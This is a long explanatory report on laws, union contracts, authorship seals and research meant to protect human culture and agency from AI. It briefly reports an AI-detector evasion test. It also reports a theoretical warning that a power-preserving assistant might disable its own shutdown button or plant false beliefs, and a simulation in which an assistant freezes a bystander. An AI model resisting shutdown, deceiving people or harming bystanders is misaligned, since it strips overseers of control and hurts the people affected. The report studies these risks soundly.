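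Human oversight also protects agency, by keeping a person able to understand, override or stop a system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most of the Act's substantive duties, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Apart from regulated products, a system counts as high-risk if its intended use falls into one of eight areas. These include education and the administration of justice, but not art, entertainment or friendship.

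Even in those areas, Gardhouse and colleagues think the oversight rules suit AI agents badly, because companies design agents to work mostly on their own. A teacher can check a single grade that an AI system suggests, but she can hardly supervise an agent that plans a term's lessons, orders the books and writes to parents while she is teaching.

One rule does apply to some companion chatbots by requiring companies to tell users if a system infers their emotions from biometric data. Such systems also generally count as high-risk. The rule could cover a chatbot that infers sadness from a man's voice, but not one that infers it from the words he types. Companies also once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the amendments now require them only to take measures to support that understanding.

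### What must carry a label

AI labelling mainly serves individual choice, since people may want to know that AI was involved before they listen, read or reply. EU law divides responsibility for labelling between the companies that supply AI systems and the people who publish the results. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for complying.

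The marking duty falls on the supplier, and an ordinary reader never sees the mark. The duty has an exception for standard editing, so correcting grammar or slightly polishing style needs no mark, but rewriting that changes a text's style or structure does. The exception would often cover the writing assistant, because it changes each draft only slightly. The loss of variety appears only across a million pieces of content, but the guidelines assess what the system does to each piece separately.

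The guidelines also list AI translation as an example of a minor change that needs no mark. That probably makes sense for a hotel menu, but a literary translator might reasonably object to it for a novel.

The visible labelling rule has bigger gaps. Professional users must disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic. For text, the duty covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An editor who reviews an AI-written report on the town budget and takes responsibility for it need not tell readers that AI wrote it. An AI-written novel needs no visible label, so the Act requires less than the Pro-Human AI Declaration demands for content that readers could mistake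 for human work.

The marking duty also doesn't cover systems that only rearrange existing material, such as playlists and recommendation systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Sahoo's selection displacement, in which AI decides which songs reach which people, can therefore happen without any marking.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, place more of the duty on platforms than the EU's Act does. Companies that generate content must add hidden data to the file and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Users who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden data and tell viewers when content is or may be AI-made. Under the EU's Act, a platform that only distributes other people's content has no labelling duty, though the Commission encourages it to preserve any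 marks already on the content.

### Companion chatbots

The best-known American laws on companion chatbots are New York's, which took effect in November 2025, and California's, which took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users.

| | California | New York | China's 2025 draft |
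|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | When a reasonable person could be misled | At the start and at least every three hours | Clearly, with reminders when a user seems dependent |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for users known to be minors | No separate rule | A reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Talk of suicide | The company must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services | The company must detect it and refer users to crisis services | A person must take over the conversation |
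| Children | Measures against sexually explicit material | No separate rule | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship |
| Who can act | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Government regulators |

The American laws bind the companies that operate the chatbots. They protect users from deception and from harm in a crisis, and California gives extra protection to children. Whether companion chatbots cause such harm is an empirical question, but the laws don't require anyone to decide how chatbots affect friendship. An adult who knows her companion is artificial can still talk to it all evening, and she learns nothing new from New York's reminder that it isn't human.

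The Chinese draft goes further and would forbid companies from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or make them addicted. The ban on replacing social interaction comes unusually close to protecting human relationships themselves. It would be hard to enforce against a company that said its goal was entertainment, however much time its users spent alone.

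The draft also shows why Kulveit and colleagues worry about shifting the burden to the state. It calls for companies to train on data that fits "core socialist values" and reflects traditional Chinese culture. A rule that protects people's friendships from AI's influence would therefore also help the government influence them. New York's reminder rule carries much less of this risk.

### A song in a living singer's style

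Suppose a producer in Nashville types one sentence asking an AI music service for a sad country song in the style of a well-known living singer. She receives lyrics, a melody and a finished vocal, and releases the song on streaming services worldwide.

Under American law, probably nobody owns the copyright in the song, so anyone could copy it. Even if the service's terms grant the producer all rights to the song, a contract can't create a copyright that the law withholds. She would own the lyrics if she had written them herself, and if she had chosen and rearranged dozens of fragments, she might own the arrangement, as Keirsey does with his picture.

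Who can object depends on what the song takes from the singer.

| What the song takes | Who can object | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her manner only, such as sparse guitar and long pauses | Usually nobody | Copyright does not cover style |
| Lyrics or a melody from one of her hits | The songwriter or music publisher | Copyright in the composition |
| A piece of an actual recording | Usually the record company | Copyright in the recording |
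| A convincing copy of her voice | The singer | Tennessee's likeness law, and NO FAKES if Congress passes it |

The singer herself may have only the last of these claims. If someone else wrote her hits and a record company owns the recordings, she has no copyright to enforce. American copyright law also allows a new recording to imitate the sound of an old one, as long as it doesn't copy the recording itself, so a producer who chose a different voice could imitate her style quite closely. A legal challenge to the training would also be uncertain to succeed, and whoever owned the songs would normally have to bring it.

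In the EU, the producer may have to disclose that the song is AI-made, even though the singer has no right to prevent the resemblance. The Commission's guidelines give AI-made music "resembling the individual style of existing artists" as an example of a creative deep fake. The duty covers the producer even in Nashville, because she authorised release in Europe. Since the song is evidently a creative work, she can disclose its origin in a way that doesn't spoil the listening, perhaps with a clear notice beside the title, and she need not name the singer. A fan who made the same song as a hobby would have no such duty.

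The music service must also add a machine-readable mark to the file. If the streaming service only distributes the song, it has no labelling duty under the AI Act, but in China it would have to check the file and flag it. In the United States, the producer must disclose the AI-made parts to the Copyright Office if she applies to register a copyright, but she doesn't necessarily have to tell her listeners.

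Suppose a thousand producers do the same, each using a different, properly labelled synthetic voice. Listeners like the style, so recommendation systems play more of it. The singer loses part of her audience, and young musicians with a more unusual sound find it harder to get heard. Nobody has broken a rule, and no single song caused the loss.

Giving the singer ownership of her style would be a poor remedy. She learned it from older singers, who learned it from others, and their record companies could use the same right to stop her. Ownership wouldn't necessarily preserve variety either, because she might license her style and voice to an AI company for a good income and approve ten thousand songs that all sound like her.

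### Losses that belong to nobody

The singer can sue over her voice, and a parent in California can sue over a chatbot that harmed his child, but nobody can sue because a country's songs have grown more alike. If a village choir closes because its members now sing with AI companions at home, no owner is due compensation and no deceived customer is due a refund. Union contracts or voluntary labels may be better suited to some of these losses, since they can protect work that no statute covers.

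A few older cultural policies work at the level of a whole market. EU law requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works, which it generally defines as works made mainly with authors and workers who live in Europe. Lawmakers wrote that definition to favour European production over Hollywood, but it also gives producers a reason to keep employing people. It protects variety much less, since a service could fill its 30% with crime dramas that all follow the same plot.

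## The view that norms, contracts and buyers' choices protect best

The case for relying on norms, contracts and buyers' choices is that culture is mostly something people do, so the people who do it may be able to protect it without giving officials power over what anyone writes or sings. A village choir that is losing members to AI has nobody to sue, but its members can agree to keep meeting and their neighbours can buy tickets. Norms also work in places where officials would be unwelcome. For example, a family can keep chatbots away from the dinner table, and a congregation can expect its priest to write his own sermons.

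Private rules can also fit each field. Film crews have long used software to erase a stunt performer's safety wires, but a poetry magazine might reject a poem because AI suggested one line. A single statute would need a definition that suited both, or a long list of exceptions. A trade can revise its own rule as the technology changes.

The state is still involved, because courts enforce contracts and labour law lets employees bargain together. But a judge who decides whether a studio broke a promise doesn't have to decide which culture deserves protection. Few of the organisations involved want to rely on private rules alone. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, supports several bills on AI. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, drew up a voluntary charter partly because governments had not committed to regulation.

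### What Hollywood's unions won

Some of the most detailed private rules on AI are in the contracts that Hollywood's unions sign with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The writers won their first AI rules in 2023, after a strike. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), explains that AI does not count as a writer under the contract. Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to fix it, hoping to pay the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract treats the person hired as the first writer, so using AI for the draft does not reduce their fee.

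The studio must also tell a writer if AI produced any of the material it gives her, and it can't require her to use AI. She may use it if the studio agrees. The rules therefore protect a writer's income and her choice of tools more than they protect unaided writing. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, hoped the deal would become a model for other creative industries (Fortune, 2023).

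The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, adds little. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the union wanted guaranteed payment but the studios refused.

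The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got more in its contract, which covers both digital replicas of real performers and "synthetics", AI-made characters who look like real people but can't be recognised as anyone in particular. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub them into another language in films that start shooting from July 2027. Previously, studios could do this without asking. This is an example of a private rule changing within a few years, once people had seen what the technology could do.

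Another new clause stops studios from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This bears on Kulveit and colleagues' worry that strikes lose their force once employers have replacements. Without the clause, a studio might have kept filming with replicas of the striking performers.

The union was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax" on the use of synthetic performers, named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production using a synthetic would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios rejected the idea because they considered such performers still hypothetical. They agreed instead that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor.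 A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this uncertainty is a deterrent, and that he expects each case to take about a month. A month's delay could easily cost a production more than hiring an actor. But the deterrent depends on how arbitrators rule, and every studio would learn from a few lenient decisions how much it could get away with. A replica can also count as human performance under this test, so studios could honour the agreement in films with very little acting, as long as the people they copied had consented and been paid.

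### Pledges and seals

Most book authors are self-employed and can't negotiate a contract like Hollywood's. The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, from October 2026, asks publishers, agents, producers and prize bodies to make promises instead. Signatories pledge to get a creator's consent before using her work to train an AI model or make a new work from it, to publish a policy on their use of AI, and to disclose AI-generated content that forms a material part of a published work. They expect creators to be equally open with them.

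Signatories also promise that, where viable alternatives exist, they will favour AI developers that license their training data when choosing what to buy. That could matter if large publishers joined, but the charter's page names only seven signatories, four of them writers' organisations and none a large publisher. None of the practical commitments involves an outside audit, so a signatory that broke its word would mainly risk embarrassment. The Society of Authors itself describes the charter as a small step that won't solve the larger threats.

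Seals on book covers help readers choose books written by people. The best known is Human Authored, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched in January 2025. Over 3,000 authors had used it for 5,000 titles by March 2026, according to Literary Hub. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI-generated material in a qualifying book's text. Authors can use a spelling checker but can't have AI rewrite whole sentences. They may brainstorm with AI only in very general terms, and using it to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the scheme.

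According to the law firm Wiggin, the British version of the seal permits brainstorming and research, so two books with the same words on the cover may have had rather different amounts of help from AI. Neither version does much to protect variety, because a novelist could probably keep her seal while using the hypothetical writing assistant if it changed only a word here and there, even as its million users drifted towards the same vocabulary.

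Other schemes check claims differently. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* compares several. Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur* reports on Books by People, a British organisation that certifies what it calls organic literature.

| Scheme | How it checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Verifies the author's identity and takes a signed declaration, but does not test the text | Non-members of the Guild, $10 a title |
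| Proudly Human | Takes a declaration, then runs the text through several AI detectors, with a person reviewing unclear cases | Applicants, $99 for a book in early 2026 |
| Books by People | Interviews the publisher, then examines manuscript history and rights agreements and analyses the book's "signature" | Publishers, through membership |
| Verify My Writing | Scores the text with the detector Pangram and awards a seal at 95 or above | Authors, up to $90 plus $10 for certificates |

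Writer Beware, which warns authors about bad deals, calls seals based on self-certification inherently deceptive, because most readers will assume that somebody checked. The Authors Guild answers that publishers already rely on authors' signed assurances that their work is original, and that an author who lies about AI breaks her licence and infringes the Guild's trademark. This is a fair reply, but liability deters only people who expect to get caught. An AI-written novel can be harder to catch than a plagiarised one, because there may be no original to compare it with. A court could make the author hand over her drafts and chat logs, but somebody would first need a reason to suspect her.

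John Degen, who helped launch the Canadian version of Human Authored in November 2026, thinks the demand for proof is misplaced. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), on his newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, he describes the seal on his own crime novel as a promise to the reader. Close to 100 Canadian authors had registered by the morning after the launch. Readers have more reason to trust such a promise from someone who meets them at book fairs and would be ashamed to lie to them than from a stranger who publishes 40 thrillers a year under different names, although the Guild's identity checks and limits on new titles should stop the crudest cases.

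### Testing the text

Proudly Human tries to supply the proof. Its founders told Schwartz they are confident their method is right 99% of the time (*My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*, 2026). They don't disclose how it works because that would help people cheat, but the secrecy also makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute reports that Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, tried to fool the AI-text detector Pangram. He had noticed that it did poorly on text that rhymed, repeated itself or used archaic language, so he built 588 AI-written samples around those weaknesses. Pangram labelled 86% of them as human.

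Suppose 1,000 authors apply for a seal, and 100 of them used AI to write their books. A test that correctly classified 99% of both human-written and AI-written books would certify 891 human-written books and one AI-written book. If the 100 authors who used AI could beat the test as often as Mantzarlis beat Pangram, it would certify 86 of their books along with the 891 human-written ones, and about 9% of the seals would be false. The real share would probably be lower, because Proudly Human combines several detectors and few novels are written in rhyme.

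The test would also reject nine honest authors in either case. Alan Finkel, the scheme's founder, told Adami that the company tells rejected applicants only that it could not confirm human authorship, and lets them appeal. That is considerate, but it might not much comfort a novelist whose publisher had already announced the seal.

Books by People examines how a book came about. This seems harder to cheat because the evidence goes beyond the finished text, but it takes more work per book, and a determined cheat could still ask an AI system for plausible earlier drafts.

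### What platforms, publishers and prizes refuse

Shops and prizes can set conditions for everyone who wants to use them. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially by AI and asked users to report tracks they suspected. Amazon set a milder rule in 2023, requiring self-publishing authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it did not share their answers with shoppers. The disclosures help Amazon manage its catalogue, but readers can't use them to decide what to buy.

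Publishers disagree about whether AI-free labels are practical. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that Belgian publishers were considering a no-AI mark, while Austrian publishers had rejected a general AI-free sticker as unworkable and were adding disclosure requirements to their contracts with authors. Contractual disclosure can distinguish between using AI to check spelling and using it to ghostwrite a book, which a single sticker cannot do.

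Private rules made quickly can also be unfair. In November 2025 the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified two works of fiction because their covers involved AI, although the authors had not designed the covers. The organisers had introduced the rule only that August, after the covers were finished, according to the publisher. A legislature would probably have allowed more time.

Some platforms use technical checks to try to verify where content came from. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Keeping it Human* describes Divine, a short-video service that checks that a video came from a real device running trusted software. But Adami points out that such credentials in general can be misled by photographing an AI-made image with a certified camera, because the new picture carries valid proof that a camera took it. Self-declaration is also unreliable in music, and Hypebot's *'Human-First'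 Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) proposes independently run certification.

### Whether audiences can tell

Buyers can protect human work only if they can recognise it or trust a label. Ordinary readers seem poor at recognising AI text. Writer Beware cites Stanford research in which people were right around half the time, about as often as by guessing. Practice can help a great deal, though. In 2025 the computer scientists Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested five people who often used chatbots for writing, and the group's majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 non-fiction articles. That test used models that are now old, and a novel from a current model might be harder to spot.

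Taste is also a poor guide to whether a human made a work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that when people love a piece of AI-generated art, they tend to think a human made it. Someone who is sure she dislikes AI art may therefore enjoy some of it, assume it is human work, and count it as evidence for her view.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) showed readers pairs of passages and asked which better matched a given style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who retold one trivial incident in dozens of styles, and the other was by the AI model GPT-4. When readers weren't told who wrote each passage, they picked the AI version 55.3% of the time. The preference is small and the task favors imitation, so the result doesn't show that the same readers would choose GPT-4 over Queneau when reading for pleasure.

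Adding labels shifted the choices of both readers and AI models. Thirteen models, acting as judges, chose the AI passages 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with correct ones. So a shop that used AI to recommend books could reproduce readers' preference for human authors, if the labels were correct.

### What a label changes

Many earlier experiments found a similar effect. *Beauty Is Human* reviews studies in which people liked the same painting less, and thought it less beautiful or valuable, when they believed AI had made it. Other studies found similar effects for music and the credibility of news headlines. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a maker and the experience they attribute to a human mind.

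Fiction may be different. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered study, readers judged short stories that were labelled human-written, labelled AI-written or unlabelled.

| Label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 4.72 |
| AI | 4.52 |
| None | 4.37 |

None of the differences was statistically reliable, and stories with no label came last, which the researchers had not predicted. But the study had only about 250 readers. If each label went to a third of them, the results would be compatible with no AI penalty or with one as large as 0.6 points. The study gives some reason to doubt that a label always matters, but it can't show that readers of fiction don't care.

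The evidence on payment is also mixed. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they were willing to pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. But people can say this without spending any money, and the figure doesn't show how much more they would pay.

*Creative destruction* (2026) measured what participants would pay, with money at stake, for simple computer games designed by other people and by AI. They were willing to pay an average of $0.47 for an AI-designed game and $0.37 for a human-designed one. In a later study, players rated the AI games as more fun, creative and polished than games by both amateurs and professionals. Watching the AI design a game helped people make better ones, but players still valued these less than the AI's games.

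The averages combine groups that received different information about who designed the games, so they don't show how much a label alone would change the price. They do suggest that a better product can outweigh buyers' preference for human makers. But a small game made for an experiment probably reflects little of its maker's life, and buyers might care much more about who wrote a memoir or a love song.

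A price premium also encourages false seals. If readers paid $5 more for a book with a seal, each false seal would be worth $5 a copy. The more buyers care about human work, the more the seals need proper checks, which cost honest authors money.

### A niche or a culture

Even a trustworthy label might preserve only a small market. Handmade furniture survives because some people pay for it, but most people own factory-made tables. If human-written novels followed the same pattern, readers who could afford them would still have a choice and a few hundred novelists might earn a living, but most children would grow up on AI-written stories. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

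Defenders of norms have two good replies. One is that people can keep doing something for each other when machines do it better, as chess players have. *Creative destruction* offers some support. It found that 81% of its game designers would pay to have their game posted on a public website for other participants, when asked in a way that gave them a reason to answer honestly. People who would pay for an audience are unlikely to stop creating just because AI is better at it. But a hobby leaves less time to practise than a job does, and many crafts take years to learn.

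The other reply is that a niche can influence everyone else. New styles of music have often started with small groups who cared a lot about who was playing and very little about polish. If a few thousand people in a city kept going to hear human bands, the next style could start there, and AI systems would probably copy it later. The niche would still help shape the wider culture, though its members might not earn much from the copies.

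Buyers' choices protect less well when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many parents would pay for AI that they would prefer no student to have. A norm can help if the group is small enough for people to notice who breaks it. Parents in one class could agree that their children will write essays without AI, but parents across a country would find it much harder to tell whether others were keeping the agreement.

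### Who the contracts leave out

Union contracts largely avoid the problem of unknown origins, because a studio knows whether it hired an actor and the union can demand an explanation. But they cover few of the people who make culture. The writers ratified their 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026), so fewer than 5,000 people voted on the terms for most of Hollywood's scripts. SAG-AFTRA is much larger, but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that turnout was 19.25%.

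American competition law generally prevents self-employed novelists and illustrators from bargaining together over fees, and a songwriter in Lagos or a subtitler in Riga has no say in Hollywood's negotiations. Defenders can answer that the big studios reach audiences everywhere, and that other employers may copy terms that the studios have shown to be workable. The charter and the seals are also meant partly for people without a union contract.

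However, copying has to keep up with new formats. Micro-dramas, shot vertically for phones in very short episodes, come under a looser part of the actors' agreement, where pay is negotiable and some of the usual terms don't apply. According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, if studios start producing them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate alone. A company without a union agreement could make the same dramas with no human cast, and SAG-AFTRA would have no contract to enforce against it.

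## The view that protection should be built into AI systems

Building protection into AI systems is attractive mainly because it can reach people whom no contract covers. A novelist with no union and a company that makes dramas with no human cast may well use the same AI model, so a change to that model can affect both. Such protection would also operate while someone is writing or talking, without waiting for a complaint that might never be made.

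### Wants that the system helped to form

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that developers should make human agency a separate target from what users intend, because a system that satisfies people's intentions can also shape those intentions. For a system that learns to win people's approval, simplifying their wants may be easier than satisfying complicated ones. People might not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

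Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as the sum of a score for each goal open to her. The score combines how much the goal would add to her well-being with how able she is to achieve it. They multiply the new score of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor, because otherwise a large gain on one goal could offset the complete loss of another.

The formula doesn't quite do what they want. Suppose a writer's poems and thrillers each score 5, and an AI system's help raises the score for her thrillers to 12 but leaves her unable to write poems. Her total rises from 10 to 12. The penalty multiplies the new score for poems, which is zero, so it changes nothing. Subtracting the size of the loss would work better, since her total would then be 12 − 5 = 7, which is less than the original 10.

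They also ran simulations in which a person chooses repeatedly among four options that pay the same on average. When the value she placed on each option drifted at random, she kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it estimated she valued most and slightly raised that option's value to her. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet over 10,000 steps one option crowded out the others. Random changes partly cancel out, but 10,000 nudges towards one option add up to as much as 50 random changes in the same direction.

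Giving the AI system a fixed record of her original values reduced the effect but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how much the system could change any value preserved her options, though Mitelut and colleagues themselves call this result trivial.

The simulated AI system was truthful and knew the person's values exactly, so honesty and good intentions are not enough if recommendations change what people value. But the researchers assumed that recommendations have this effect and did not measure it in real people. They support their larger claim, that highly capable systems would come to simplify human wants as a strategy, only with argument.

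Mitelut and colleagues propose adding a separate term for everyone's future agency to whatever else an AI system maximises. They argue that understanding human values would not be enough to make a system protect agency, even though people value having options, because the system would trade it away a little at a time if agency were only one value among many. They admit that nobody could compute the term exactly, and suggest checking a system's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the meantime.

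### Counting the futures a person can reach

Engineers have an older measure that they can compute, at least in small worlds. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

empowerment = maximum of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is what the person does and S is the state of the world some steps later. H(S) is the uncertainty about that later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. The difference, called mutual information, is how much we learn about the later state from knowing her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions, so empowerment describes what she could do rather than what she usually does.

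If each action has one certain result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results they can reach. A writer who can produce eight different drafts has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and one who can produce two has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Variety is a separate matter. Suppose a writing assistant offers all its users the same eight drafts, and we measure variety by the entropy of the drafts they end up with.

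| What happens | Empowerment of each user | Variety among users |
|---|---|---|
| Eight drafts, and users' choices are spread evenly | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Two drafts, and users' choices are spread evenly | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Eight drafts, but the assistant picks one at random whatever the user does | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Eight drafts, and everyone accepts the first | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The last row resembles the case of the writing assistant with a million users. Users could still write any of the eight drafts, so empowerment stays at 3 bits even though everyone writes the same one. A developer who measured only empowerment would have no reason to change anything.

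Some researchers calculate empowerment from people's actual behaviour instead of the maximum they could achieve, and call this effective empowerment. A user who always accepts the first draft scores 0 bits, whether they can't refuse it or like it best. Users who choose evenly from eight drafts score 3 bits, even if all eight share one style.

### Assistants that aim to empower

Du and colleagues were the first to test empowerment-based assistance with real users. They began with a simulated grid in which heavy blocks trapped a person. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. One version inferred her goal from her movements, while another moved blocks so that she could reach more places.

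When blocks surrounded her on all sides, the version that inferred goals always succeeded if it had only two possible goals to choose from and one was correct. If every square was a possible goal, it succeeded in half the trials. Sometimes it put a block on her real goal, and she then waited beside it, which gave no further clue about where she wanted to go. The empowerment version succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for correct inference from two goals.

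Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that shared the controls. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot rewarded for empowerment as well as for landing, and 17% of the time with one rewarded only for landing. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft could reach in random trials.

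When the researchers gave this reward too much weight, the copilot hovered and stopped the player from landing, because a hovering craft can reach more places than one on the ground. Much of cultural life also involves giving up alternatives, as when someone finishes a novel, joins a choir or marries. An assistant trained only to keep options open might keep a novelist revising for years.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant fills in predictable text and stops where the programmer's next choice is hard to predict, leaving that decision to her. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them.

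A writing assistant built this way might finish "Yours sincerely" but leave the opening line of a story alone. That would protect authorship better than an assistant that rewrites whole drafts. However, it relies on a model's estimate of what is predictable, so a writer whose unusual phrase begins like a common one could still get the common ending. This might happen more often to speakers of a dialect.

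### Counting the goals a person can attain

Empowerment takes no account of human mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on the goals a person could attain, given how she and other people are likely to behave. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version largely from explicit axioms. Leaving aside a discount for delay, a person's power is

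log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)².

Squaring gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. If she can attain any of eight drafts for certain, her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as her empowerment. If eight drafts confuse her and she gets the one she wants only half the time, her power is log₂ (8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit. If she would succeed 60% of the time with six drafts, her power would be log₂ (6 × 0.6²), or about 1.1 bits. An assistant that maximised her power would therefore offer six drafts, whereas one that maximised her empowerment would offer all eight.

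The measure also covers groups. The assistant adds up 2^(−ξI) for everyone, where I is a person's power and ξ controls how strongly the assistant avoids inequality, and tries to keep the total low. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 for their 2025 experiment. If two people have 1 bit of power each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's last choice reduces her power to 0 and raises her term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains.

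That protection weakens as the group grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that the combined gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each cannot outweigh the loss of her last choice. With ξ = 1, large enough gains for two other people could outweigh it. Protecting her against the gains of a million others would take a ξ of about 20. A cultural minority's protection would therefore depend heavily on the value someone chooses for ξ.

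Their assistant never tries to learn what a person actually wants, so it has no incentive to simplify her wants, which is one of the incentives that worry Mitelut and colleagues. For the same reason, the measure doesn't change when her wants do. If all her friends came to want the same draft, everyone's measured power would stay the same.

The experimental evidence is slight. In a small grid with one person behind a locked door, the assistant learned to fetch a key, open the door and step out of the way in all five training runs. The 2026 paper is theoretical and includes warnings that an assistant might disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would leave them less able to attain their goals, though few people would call that protecting agency.

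### Power taken from bystanders

An assistant can empower its user while disempowering someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated grids. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander lost power.

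| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant could leave the bystander worse off without acting against her. In one layout, she started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. In another, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant in the 96% case froze her because her movements interfered with its inference about the user. Their definition counts any loss of power, however small, so the rates don't show how much bystanders lost.

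The researchers also trained an assistant to empower both people equally. Among 106 layouts where the assistant that empowered only the user had reduced the bystander's power, the joint version increased her power in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

Bystanders in culture are harder to include. A writing assistant's bystanders include readers, rival authors and children who haven't yet learned to write, and nobody can list the actions open to all of them. Yang and colleagues see this difficulty even with several simulated bystanders.

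### Testing language models

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how 25 language models from five developers responded to six kinds of request. For each kind, they used an AI model to write candidate requests and selected 500 of them. A second model marked the answers against a list of faults.

| Behaviour | What the test looks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
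| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes more than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, even if she asks the model to make it | 39.2% |
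| Encourage learning | Guides a student towards an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and those from xAI, the developer of Grok, 17.8%. Newer models sometimes did worse. Claude 3.5 models scored 89–94% on social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored 12–24%.

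To check the marking, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 answers. The AI marker's marks agreed moderately with their average judgement, and more closely than individual people's marks agreed with the rest of the group's. This suggests the marking was reasonably consistent, but also shows how much people disagree about what supporting agency involves.

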